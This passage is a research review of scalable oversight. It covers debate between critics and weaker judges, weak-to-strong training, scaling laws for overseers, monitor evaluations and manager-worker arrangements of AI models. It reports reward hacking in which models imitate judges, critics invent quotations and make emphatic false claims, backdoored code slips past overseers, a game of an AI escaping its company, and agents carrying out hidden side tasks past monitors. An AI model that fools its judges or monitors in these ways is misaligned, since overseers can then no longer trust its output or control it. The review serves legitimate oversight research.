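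Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1 instead of accuracy. For correct answers, F1 combines the share of accepted answers that are correct (*P*) with the share of correct answers that the judge accepts (*R*), as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). F1 for wrong answers is calculated the same way from the judge's rejections, and macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. If 80 of 100 answers are correct, a judge that accepts everything is 80% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 44%, because its F1 is 89% for correct answers and zero for wrong ones.

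The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved alone and the change in the judge's macro-F1 when a critic joined. The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the problem itself when its verdict was correct.

| Task | Stronger model (solved alone) | Judge (solved alone) | Change with a critic (points) | Judge checked, consultancy (%) | Judge checked, debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
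| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2) | +14.0 | 99 | 98 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2) | Qwen3-4B (52.0) | −0.2 | 67 | 53 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0) | +1.4 | 82 | 31 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5) | +14.0 | 88 | 91 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8) | +15.7 | 100 | 100 |

Debate clearly helped three pairs and made no significant difference to the other two. With simpler instructions to the judge, the gain for the largest Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points, so the three gains range from about 7 to 16 points. In those pairs, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected about as many correct answers as before.

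The capability gap doesn't explain why only some judges benefited. The largest Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair had almost the same gap, 8.5 and 8.7 points, but only the Qwen judge benefited. Elasky and colleagues propose that a critic helps only if it is better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge that sees only the answer, and if the judge checks the critic's claims instead of repeating them. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked less once it had a critique to read.

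Both conditions held in three pairs and both failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether each one matters separately. Five pairs is also a very small sample, and the two puzzle pairs differ from the code pairs in both task and models. Elasky and colleagues describe the condition as a hypothesis that fits their data.

Where debate worked, the judges' macro-F1 ended up within three points of the critic's. A developer who trusted the critic could therefore get about the same result by using its verdicts directly. A developer might still keep the weaker judge because it may be more trustworthy, or because the critic's incentives differ from the judge's, as they do when training rewards the critic for opposing every answer.

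Almost all the benefit came from a single critique. In the three successful pairs, a judge that saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as after a full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. In the largest Qwen pair, a second consultant arguing for the solution used about as much computation as a critic but made no significant difference.

In every pair, the stronger model and the judge came from the same company. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an online discussion of the experiment, suggests that a critic from the judge's own model family might miss the same errors as the judge. A critic from another family might therefore help more, though the judge might find its objections harder to use.

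### Training against a judge that can be fooled

A model that trains against a judge can raise its score without doing the task better, which is called reward hacking.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which a four-billion-parameter model was trained on grade-school mathematics with itself as the judge. The share of its answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%. When the same training method rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's acceptance rate barely changed, so the increase came from rewarding the judge's approval.

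Judges from other families were also fooled. After one round of training, judges from three model families all accepted the model's answers to 255 questions where at least one of them had not accepted its earlier answer. On 117 of those questions, none of the three had accepted the earlier answer. Judges from different families make different mistakes, but switching to a judge from another family may offer less protection than this difference suggests.

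### Google DeepMind's training experiment

Kenton and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic can prevent this when the judge is weaker than the model in training. One model, comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both generator and critic on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout. It voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct, and the votes determined how the reward was split between the two roles. Reinforcement learning then updated the shared model on both roles.

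The researchers knew the true answers but used them only to measure progress. They also trained other copies of the model without a critic, and one copy on the true answers, to see how far each method fell short.

Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. It inserted remarks that imitated the judge or the critic, used authoritative language and sometimes declared the problem flawed. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained such imitation. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell.

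To track how well the judge was doing, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely verdicts match the truth:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and wrong answers the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and correct answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. The two verifiers in the earlier example, which caught 20% and 70% of the wrong answers, would score 0.22 and 0.68. Without a critic, the judge's score fell steadily during training, but with one it stayed stable for much longer.

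At its peak, the model trained with a critic solved 74.7% of new problems, about two percentage points more than the model trained without one. The reported 45% recovery of the gap uses training without a critic as its baseline. Most weak-to-strong experiments instead use the judge's own accuracy. With that baseline, training with a critic would recover 76% of the gap, and training without one would recover 56%.

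Comparing peak accuracy may understate the critic's practical benefit. Someone training without true answers can't see when accuracy peaks, and would probably keep training as the model got worse. With a critic, accuracy levelled off instead of collapsing, so stopping at the right moment mattered less. However, debate took more training steps to reach its peak, and the results come from only three runs without a critic, four runs with a critic, and one run with true answers.

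The researchers tried other remedies besides adding a critic. Showing the judge two solutions and asking it to choose the better one led to faster reward hacking. Making the generator write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, perhaps because the format interfered with solving the problem.

### Why the critics needed word limits

In early runs without a length limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy then collapsed. If the judge rejects nearly every solution, good and bad solutions earn about the same reward, so the generator presumably has little to learn from.

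The researchers limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and penalised any that went over. The limits stopped the critic from dominating, and accuracy followed a similar pattern under all three. But a critic may be unable to explain a subtle mistake in so few words.

The critics still tried to win by other means. Some pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, while others complained about ambiguous wording or used bold type and capital letters to announce a catastrophic flaw. Under one set of instructions, the critic had to be honest and confirm correct solutions. It often confirmed them early in training but rarely by the end, because the reward favoured opposition regardless of the instructions.

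Kenton and colleagues accept some dishonesty from the critic because after training they use the model only to write solutions. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues one side as strongly as possible. But a false criticism can mislead the judge, and the model that learns to criticise is the same one that learns to write solutions. They measured whether the solutions became more accurate, but not whether learning to argue dishonestly affected the model's behaviour elsewhere.

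A separate test suggests that judges can be hard to persuade of the truth. Kenton and colleagues kept the generator fixed and trained the critic using true answers. The critic learned to recognise correct solutions fairly well when rewarded for its own verdict, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right one. The researchers suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy, or the judge too resistant to changing its verdict.

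### What a rebuttal adds

Kenton and colleagues also made the judge weaker by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its written evaluation to fewer than 50 words. The judge could then do very little of the mathematics itself, and the critic learned to exploit this by inventing quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the generator had misread the problem. The critic often persuaded the judge.

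When the generator could rebut the critique, the weakened judge stayed more accurate during training than with a critique alone. Training without a critic did worst. With a rebuttal, the generator was nearly as accurate as it was with the normal judge and a single critique. In early tests with the normal judge, a rebuttal made no difference.

This is compatible with Elasky and colleagues' finding that rebuttals added nothing. In their successful pairs, the judge usually checked the critique itself, and the critic wasn't rewarded for making false claims. A judge needs rebuttals more when it can't check a claim. But the rebuttals were also not very carefully argued, since the generator copied the critic's bold type and capitals and added its own accusations.

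### When the critic exploits the judge

Kenton and colleagues note that another team ran a similar experiment at about the same time, and that the critic's influence over the judge grew during training. A Qwen model with 30 billion parameters was both the generator and the critic on competition mathematics, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B was one of the judges. The critic learned to condemn nearly every solution in harsh, emphatic language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. In a version with more turns, the critic first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in its final statement, when the generator could no longer reply.

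Even so, the generator became more accurate than it did without a critic, though less accurate than it did with true answers. This can happen if better solutions still get slightly more votes than worse ones, since training depends on the differences between rewards. Adding a critic improved the generator in both experiments, but the judge's verdicts remained reliable in only one.

Kenton and colleagues think the task partly explains the difference. The Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, so the other team weakened it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. DeepMind used harder problems and more capable models. DeepMind's word limits probably mattered too, because its critics won almost every time without them. The other team's result also comes from an early set of runs with a single random seed, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

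Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested in 2026 whether the critic has to be trained at all. Instead of training models, it had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then chose among them using a weaker judge's scores. The method simulates drawing *n* solutions at random, with repeats allowed, and keeping the one the judge likes best. If a solution ranks *r*th from the bottom among *N*, the chance of choosing it is

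(*r*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions and *n* = 10, the solution the judge scores highest has an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% at random. Increasing *n* makes high-scoring solutions more likely to be selected, roughly as further training would. The same method can select the critiques that lower a solution's score the most.

On programming problems and formal proofs, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone reduced the share that were correct. Adding a critic counteracted this decline, but selecting more damaging critiques made almost no further difference. A rebuttal helped on programming problems and grid puzzles but lowered accuracy on formal proofs.

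This seems to conflict with DeepMind's early tests, in which a critic that did not learn alongside the generator did no better than having no critic. Selecting among 50 existing solutions may not push hard enough to expose the critic's weaknesses, whereas over a long training run the generator can find new ways around a critic that never changes. However, Arcadia Alignment used only 28 problems in its main tests and could not rule out a small benefit from improving the critic.

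Changing the rules of debate may not remove such problems. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models on prover-estimator debate, the version designed to deal with hidden flaws. They report misaligned incentives even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

### Do people make better judges?

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI judges on the same material. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about little-known scientific and technical developments, with one true and one false statement in each pair. The statements in one pair differed on whether US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only supported exploratory research.

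Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair of statements for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Judges chose one statement before reading the debate and again afterwards. The researchers recruited 507 people for five versions of the experiment. In each version, about half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

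In the main debate test, the share of people who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, accuracy stayed about the same, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after.

The gain from debate was statistically significant, but its size is uncertain. The percentages correspond to 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people, and 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing. The group also started below 50%, so some of the rise could be a return to chance. In two other groups, which read debates before discussing them, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%, but neither increase was significant after correction for multiple tests.

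The AI judges started with much more knowledge than the human judges. To give them similar initial errors, Carro and colleagues also told the models to adopt a belief about the topic that was true in half of the tests and false in the other half. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after debate, with and without these assigned beliefs.

| AI judge | No assigned belief: before | No assigned belief: after | Assigned belief: before | Assigned belief: after |
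|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 | 52.3 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 | 51.5 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 | 53.8 | 60.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | 50.3 | 60.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | 52.5 | 53.8 |

Only three of these ten changes were statistically significant: GPT-5.2 improved without an assigned belief, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved with one. Among smaller open models, Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5% when it judged without an assigned belief.

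The title's contrast between people and AI is therefore too simple. Some AI judges improved, and without assigned beliefs, all five in the table were far more accurate than people even after the debate. They had less room to improve, partly because the relevant facts were probably in their training data. Assigning them false beliefs created more room but also gave them conflicting instructions. They had to play someone who held the belief, but change their answer if the debate was convincing enough. A model that kept the false belief may have been following the first instruction.

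People were more often correct when they reported high confidence. Across the debate and group-discussion tests, 61.3% of people's answers after a debate were correct, compared with 75.0% of the answers in which they reported at least 85% confidence. Only about 28% of answers met that threshold, so a system that relied on it would need another way to settle the rest.

### Persuasion that works for either side

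Human judges can also respond to tricks unrelated to the evidence. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 369 people each read a debate about a detective story and decided which of two suspects was guilty. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to use logical fallacies, unnecessary jargon, extra length or anchoring (here, giving a piece of information undue weight by putting it first).

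These tricks moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers applied them equally to debaters accusing the culprit and debaters accusing an innocent suspect, so the shift measures persuasion rather than accuracy. The estimates for individual tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant.

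Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it changed at least one of six AI judges' verdicts in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction, so ordinary rhetoric might have a smaller effect than they found. But training a model to win debates would select arguments in a similar way, because those that win would become more common. Carro and colleagues' debaters had not been trained to persuade their judges, so the human judges' gains in that study might disappear with debaters who had been.

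### Does the task, the judge or the training explain the disagreement?

Early results differ in large part because some judges lacked information that the debaters had. The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues is good evidence for this, because the same judge models clearly benefited from debate when a text was hidden from them, and benefited much less when nothing was hidden. This explanation also fits Carro and colleagues' results, since debaters could tell human judges facts they had never heard, while most of the AI judges probably knew those facts already.

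Debate seems to help less when the judge already knows the answer, or when it can't evaluate the arguments and may accept bad ones. Several of the weakest models did worse after a debate, as did some judges that were nearly as capable as the debaters. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the gap in ability between judge and debaters is neither very small nor very large, but they didn't isolate this gap from other differences between the models. Elasky and colleagues found opposite results for two pairs of models with nearly equal gaps, which is a reason to test a judge with a critic before relying on it.

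Most studies without training measure whether a critic helps the judge reach better verdicts on a fixed set of debates. DeepMind trained a model, so it measured whether the model became better at solving problems and whether the judge remained hard to fool as the model changed. A critic that makes little difference to the verdicts at the start of training could still keep them from getting worse later.

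*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), an earlier training study, also measured verdicts. It found that judges answered questions about a text more accurately when the debaters had been trained to win through self-play. Each debater had to defend whichever answer it was given. This result doesn't show that a critic will improve a model's solutions, and DeepMind's result doesn't show that debate will make people better judges.

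No experiment has varied the task, the judge and the training together. DeepMind came closest to testing the judge's effect, by weakening the judge while keeping the same kind of mathematics problems. The main training experiments also used tasks with known answers, because researchers needed the answers to detect reward hacking. A critic would be more useful on questions of taste or research quality, but it would also be harder to tell whether the critic had found a flaw or merely sounded convincing.

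### Letting the models change their minds

Debate may make a weak judge's task too hard by forcing the stronger models to keep disagreeing. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, let the models cooperate instead. Two models start with different answers and look for the claim their disagreement depends on. After each exchange, either may adopt the other's answer. The judge reads the discussion and decides, whether or not the models have agreed.

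On difficult questions in science and other subjects, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with ordinary debate, which is about what they would get by guessing between the two answers. The tests focused on questions where the models initially disagreed and at least one was right, so they don't cover mistakes both models make from the start.

When the models agree, the judge is expected to accept their answer almost every time. Jiang and colleagues therefore predict that accuracy will depend mainly on the stronger models, and that the judge's ability will matter little if the models usually agree. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the judge keeps formal authority, but the models it supervises gain real authority. The method assumes that these models are honest. If they share a false belief or both try to mislead the judge, neither model has a reason to object.

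## How large a capability gap can supervision bridge?

Weaker reviewers did harm more often when the model they reviewed was much stronger, but two judges with almost the same capability gap got opposite results from debate. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to work out how the chance of successful supervision changes as the gap grows. They treated supervision as a game between an overseer and an opponent trying to get past it, and had up to 14 language models play both roles against each other.

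### Elo ratings for overseers

The players get ratings on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If the overseer's rating is *G* and the opponent's is *H*, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*) / 400)).

If the opponent leads the overseer by 400 points, the opponent should win about 91% of games. With a 200-point lead, it should win about 76%.

Each model has two ratings in every game, one as overseer and one as opponent, because a model that is good at spotting lies may be bad at telling them. Engels and colleagues measure general capability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, so the capability gap here is a difference in Arena ratings, not in accuracy.

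They assume that skill at a game has a floor and a ceiling. Below some level of general capability, a model can't play at all. Above some higher level, more capability makes no difference, as in tic-tac-toe, where two perfect players always draw. In between, the game rating rises linearly with general capability. They tested this on a simple counting game in which players take turns adding between one and four to a total, and the first to reach 21 wins. The models' ratings roughly followed the predicted shape and levelled off once models had found the winning strategy.

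The slope of that line determines how much a capability gap matters. Suppose an overseer and an opponent of equal general capability are evenly matched in the game, and the opponent then gains 400 points of general capability. If the opponent's slope is 0.25, it gains only 100 points in the game, and the overseer still wins 36% of the time. If the slope is 2, it gains 800 points, and the overseer wins 1% of the time. If the overseer's slope is steeper than the opponent's, the same 400-point gap becomes easier to bridge as both sides become more capable in later generations of models.

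### Success in four games

In Mafia, one player is secretly the killer, and five villagers act as overseers, trying to identify the killer through discussion and votes before too many of them are eliminated. In Debate, a judge picks between two debaters who defend opposite answers. In Backdoor Code, the opponent alters a working program so that it still passes its tests but fails on one input the opponent chooses, and the overseer must notice that something is wrong. In Wargames, the opponent plays an AI that tries to escape from a fictional company over five simulated months, and the overseer plays the monitor that tries to stop it. A third model narrates the story and decides whether the AI escaped.

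| Game | Effect of greater general capability | Overseer's success at a gap of 400 points (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7 |
| Mafia | Both sides improve, villagers faster | 13.5 |
| Backdoor Code | Both sides improve, attackers faster | 10.0 |
| Wargames | Monitors improve, escaping AIs hardly do | 9.4 |

Debate has the highest success rate, but its 51.7% is barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing. In the other games, a player who acts at random almost never wins.

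Wargames has favourable slopes but the lowest success rate. If a more capable AI is hardly better at escaping, a wide capability gap should only slightly reduce the monitor's success rate, so the game is presumably hard for the monitor at any gap.

None of these games was played at a gap of 400 points. The models' Arena ratings ranged from 1,103 to 1,377, a spread of 274, and Engels and colleagues extended the fitted lines beyond that range, assuming they would not level off. This matters most for Backdoor Code. In the games played, even the strongest attackers barely exceeded a 50% success rate against the weakest overseers. More capable attackers did better because more of their planted flaws worked, not because their working flaws were more likely to escape detection. That kind of improvement should end when nearly every attempt works, so the 10.0% estimate may be too pessimistic.

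The researchers' online summary, also titled *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, reports that success falls quickly to zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points, except in debate, where it levels off near 50%.

### Nested oversight

A wide gap might be easier to bridge in small steps. In nested oversight, a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of the next. Each small step is more likely to succeed than a single large one, but every step has to succeed.

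Suppose the total gap is 400 points and both sides have a slope of 1. Let *h* be the overseer's lead in the game over an opponent of equal general capability. With one step of 400 points, the overseer is 400 − *h* points behind in the game. With two steps of 200, it is 200 − *h* points behind in each game.

| Overseer's head start (points) | One step of 400: success (%) | One step of 200: success (%) | Two steps of 200: both succeed (%) |
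|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1 | 24.0 | 5.8 |
| 200 | 24.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| 400 | 50.0 | 76.0 | 57.7 |

To find where two steps start to pay off, let *q* be the odds against the overseer in a small step, 10^((200 − *h*)/400). The odds against it in the large step are √10 times as high. Two steps are better if

(1 + *q*)² < 1 + √10 × *q*,

which simplifies to *q* < √10 − 2, or about 1.16. The overseer must therefore win each small step at least 46% of the time, which takes a head start of about 174 points. With a smaller head start, the second game adds more risk than the smaller gap removes.

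For a total gap of *D* points and *n* equal steps, the chance that all of them succeed is

(1 + 10^((*D*/*n* − *h*)/400))^(−*n*).

Engels and colleagues calculated this for up to 20 steps. They prove that one step is best if the overseer has no head start or is very far behind, and their calculations suggest that one step is also best between those extremes. If the head start is very large, the best number of steps approaches *D* × ln(10)/400, or one step for every 174 points. The best number for a gap of 1,500 points would then be about nine. In some hypothetical games, choosing the best number of steps raises the overseer's chance of success from about 5% to 95%.

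None of the four real games comes close to that. The success rates at 400 points already assume the best number of steps, so nested oversight cannot improve on them. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number grows with the gap because overseers improve faster than their opponents. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best only over a middle range of gaps. Beyond that range, a single step is better because attackers improve faster than overseers.

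### Are the steps independent?

The calculation multiplies the success rates of the steps, treating each step as an independent game. Engels and colleagues ran only single steps, and they acknowledge that in practice one step could affect the next, for better or worse.

A chain of steps would succeed more often if its failures tended to happen together, because one failure is enough to break a chain and further failures in the same chain do no more harm. If two steps each succeed 76% of the time and their failures have a correlation of 0.3, both succeed about 63% of the time, compared with about 58% if the failures were independent. Shared mistakes are harmful, however, when two models check the same answer.

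A flaw that passes from one model to the next would do more damage. Suppose the first supervisor misses a subtle fault in the second model, which then misses the same fault in the third. If this lowers the second step's success rate from 76% to 60%, the chain succeeds 46% of the time, less than the 50% for a single large step. A company would probably build such a chain from its own models, and Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer or with the same base architecture make more similar mistakes. Since more capable models also share more mistakes, success rates might fall most in the later steps.

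Supervision may also have to succeed many times. If a company repeats the process with each new generation of models and the process fails 10% of the time, the chance of no failures drops below half after seven generations.

### Can one number measure capability?

Arena ratings reflect what people like in an answer as well as the model's capability. Engels and colleagues suspect this is why some weaker models didn't fit the predicted curve in the counting game. Carro and colleagues argue that every way of measuring the gap has limitations. They recommend experiments in which the stronger models are ahead in several abilities, such as reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, because future systems will probably be ahead in several too.

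General capability may also predict little about how well a model supervises. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) tested whether nine models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, could tell when an assistant had revealed one customer's data to another. In the easiest version, the leaked value was obviously the wrong kind, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. A 20-line program that checked each value's type caught every leak with no false alarms. The models averaged 60.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. More capable models were not clearly better, although a sample of nine could reveal only a large effect. Telling the models to check whether the value was the right kind for the field raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%. On this task, a developer would probably gain more from better instructions than from a more capable monitor.

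### From games to real work

The games are also much simpler than real supervision. Engels and colleagues told the opponents to deceive instead of training them to, and a model that can describe an escape in a story may be unable to carry one out. The planted flaws were often obvious to people, but a real attack might be spread over several files. The Debate game may make the judge's task too easy, because two advanced debaters could cooperate to mislead it.

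Work from 2026 uses newer models and tasks closer to what agents do in practice. In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, gave agents a side task to carry out alongside an ordinary one and had another model look for signs of it. The relative strength of agent and monitor affected how accurately the monitor detected these side tasks, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

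*Interactive Monitoring* (2026) tested monitors that could question the agent about its behaviour. The monitors included Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash, and the study compared models' general capability using the Epoch Capabilities Index. When the monitor was weaker than the agent, intensive questioning lowered the rate at which agents completed side tasks by 13.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 23.9), compared with agents that only expected oversight. When the monitor was stronger, the reduction was 27.2 points (11.1 to 43.9).

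Weaker monitors were still useful, since misconduct fell in all six pairings. But the intervals overlap, and the monitors asked different questions at different rates, so the researchers don't claim that the capability gap caused the difference. The experiment also measures whether questioning prevents misconduct, which the four games don't test.

### Bootstrapping through intermediate models

Training a model on a weaker model's labels can also be done in steps, but here the losses at each step don't have to multiply, because a student can outperform its teacher.

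Burns and colleagues tried bootstrapping on chess puzzles, using two models intermediate in size between the weakest teacher and the largest student. Each model learned from the labels of the one before. When students learned directly from the weakest teacher, larger students did hardly any better than smaller ones. With the intermediate models, accuracy kept rising with size. On their other tasks, bootstrapping helped little or not at all.

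*Trust Functions* also tests a chain on chess puzzles, from a model with 0.6 billion parameters up to one with 14 billion. With randomly chosen labels, the chain brought the largest model to 39.1%, compared with 38.1% when it learned directly from the smallest. When a filter chose the same number of labels, taking those it rated most reliable, the chain reached 48.2% and direct training 44.1%. Most of the improvement came from the filter, which also increased the chain's advantage over direct training, presumably because fewer mistakes passed from one model to the next. The researchers trained the filter on chess puzzles with known answers, which a supervisor of superhuman models might not have.

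*Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result in mathematics. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, first learned from known correct answers through reinforcement learning. Larger students then wrote their own solutions, and their teacher scored each word or part of a word by how likely the teacher was to write it. A 14-billion-parameter student reached 77.7% when it learned directly from the smallest model, which scored only 39.8% itself, and 76.8% when it learned through a chain of intermediate models.

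All eight chains did slightly worse than direct training. The differences were mostly about a point and came from single runs, so they are better evidence that the chains didn't help than that they did harm. One intermediate model scored 53.0%, well above the original teacher, but its student did a little worse than the original teacher's student. Bao and colleagues suggest that a higher-scoring teacher helps only if it has something new to teach, and here every model in the chain passed on what the smallest one had learned.

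The training method mattered much more than the number of steps. Starting with imitation of the smallest teacher's written solutions lowered the best score by 6.6 points for the 3-billion-parameter student, 15.7 for the 7-billion one and 19.4 for the 14-billion one. The loss grew with the gap between student and teacher because imitation pulled every student down to about the teacher's level, and later training didn't make up for it.

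## What happens when authority and ability are assigned to different models?

In most experiments on weak supervision, the weaker model always judges and the stronger one always does the work. Testing only one arrangement gives little evidence about whether the assignment of roles matters. If a strong model directs a weak one and the pair does well, the strong model's judgement may be the reason, but so may the extra attempts, the extra computation or the splitting of the task into steps. To isolate the effect of authority, researchers have to swap the roles and keep the models, steps and budget the same.

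Xiang and colleagues' code-review experiment tested Claude and Codex in all four combinations of drafter and reviewer. The reviewer had the deciding role because it wrote the final program, and Claude was the stronger model. The pair solved 89.7% of the problems when Claude reviewed Codex's drafts and 82.8% when Codex reviewed Claude's. Claude solved 91.4% when reviewing its own drafts, and Codex solved 84.5% when reviewing its own.

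Replacing Codex with Claude as the reviewer added 8.6 points when Claude wrote the first draft and 5.2 when Codex did, averaging 6.9. Replacing Codex with Claude as the first writer added 1.7 points when Claude reviewed and subtracted 1.7 when Codex reviewed, averaging zero. In this small experiment, the stronger model helped only in the deciding role.

The two mixed pairs are enough to calculate this difference. If *S*(*d*, *w*) is the success rate when model *d* decides and model *w* works, then

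average gain from a stronger decider − average gain from a stronger worker = *S*(strong, weak) − *S*(weak, strong).

Here the difference is 89.7 − 82.8, or 6.9 points. A role swap therefore shows which role the stronger model is more useful in, but judging whether the team is worth having requires a comparison with each model working alone. Claude alone solved 91.4% of the problems, so no pair beat it.

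The reviewers in that experiment could write the whole program themselves. Authority and ability are more separate when the model in charge can't work on the task directly.

### Managers that direct and managers that only review

Liu (2026), in *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?*, put Claude Sonnet 4.6 in charge of the weaker GPT-5-mini on software bugs from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. The manager could only read and write text. The worker could open files, edit code and run commands. They worked in four steps:

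1. The manager reads the bug report and sets two or three exploration tasks, such as finding a function and reporting how it handles a missing value.
2. The manager reads the worker's reports and either asks for more or writes a plan, often with the exact code changes. It has three rounds to do this.
3. The worker carries out the plan and may adapt it to what it finds in the code.
4. The manager approves the change or sends it back with corrections, which the worker must then follow exactly.

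The manager doesn't have a veto. After three attempts, the pipeline returns the worker's latest change even if the manager has rejected it.

Liu compared this with a simpler loop in which the worker could try any fix for the bug and the manager only reviewed the result.

| Arrangement | Solved, 200 tasks (%) | Solved, subset of 50 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong manager directs weak worker | 62 | 64 |
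| Strong model alone | 60 | 58 |
| Strong manager only reviews weak worker | 53 | not listed |
| Weak model alone | 51 | 44 |
| Weak manager directs weak worker | not tested | 42 |

With a strong manager, the weak worker did about as well as the strong model alone. By Liu's estimates, this pairing cut use of the expensive strong model from 30,000 tokens per task to about 6,600, but more than doubled the total number of tokens used.

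Review alone added only two points to the weak model's score, and direction added nine more. Telling the worker where to look and what to change evidently helped much more than being able to reject a finished change. But some of the difference may be due to the worker getting more sessions per task in the full pipeline, four to twelve instead of two or three.

Liu concludes that a weak manager is worse than no manager, based on 21 of 50 tasks solved with one and 22 without. When Liu ran one configuration twice on the same ten tasks, it solved five the first time and four the second. The weak manager didn't noticeably help, but a one-task difference isn't enough to show that it did harm.

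Comparing the two managers is more informative. With the same worker and the same steps, the strong manager's team solved 32 of the 50 tasks and the weak manager's team solved 21. This is fairly good evidence that a manager's ability matters, but it may somewhat overstate the strong manager's advantage. Liu chose the style of instruction to the worker by testing three styles on 50 tasks, where the chosen style also scored 32 and the others scored 26 and 27.

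Liu did not test a weak manager over a strong worker, the combination that matters most for supervising models more capable than their supervisors. The weak manager often wrote plausible plans that named files that don't exist or missed the cause of the bug, and the weak worker followed them. A strong worker might also follow such a plan and fail, or it might detect that the file doesn't exist, find the real cause and fix the bug anyway. In the second case, the manager would only nominally be in charge.

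### Weak orchestrators over strong workers

Liu cites an earlier finding from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) that seems to point the other way. According to Liu, teams with a weak orchestrator and strong sub-agents beat teams of strong models by 31%. (An orchestrator splits a task among other agents and combines their results.) The paper's result is much narrower than Liu's summary suggests.

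On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 100 questions that require searching many web pages, a team scored 42% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 directed agents running on the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 32% when Sonnet 4.5 filled every role. That is a relative increase of 31%, but a ten-point difference on 100 questions could be chance. The same kind of mixture made teams of OpenAI and Google models worse. Among 13 mixed teams in a further check, those with an orchestrator scored an average of 12.6 points lower than teams made up entirely of the stronger model.

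With all three companies' models, strong sub-agents under a weak orchestrator did better on this task than weak sub-agents under a strong one. The stronger model was therefore more useful as a worker here, but the experiment doesn't show that a weak model is a better manager.

*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) found almost the reverse on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for assistants that can use tools. An orchestrator with 8 billion parameters scored 23.0 with sub-agents of either 1.7 billion or 8 billion parameters and 23.6 with sub-agents of 32 billion, so stronger sub-agents added almost nothing. They mattered more when the orchestrator answered without reasoning first, with scores of 7.9 and 13.3. Switching on the small orchestrator's reasoning helped more than replacing it with one four times as large.

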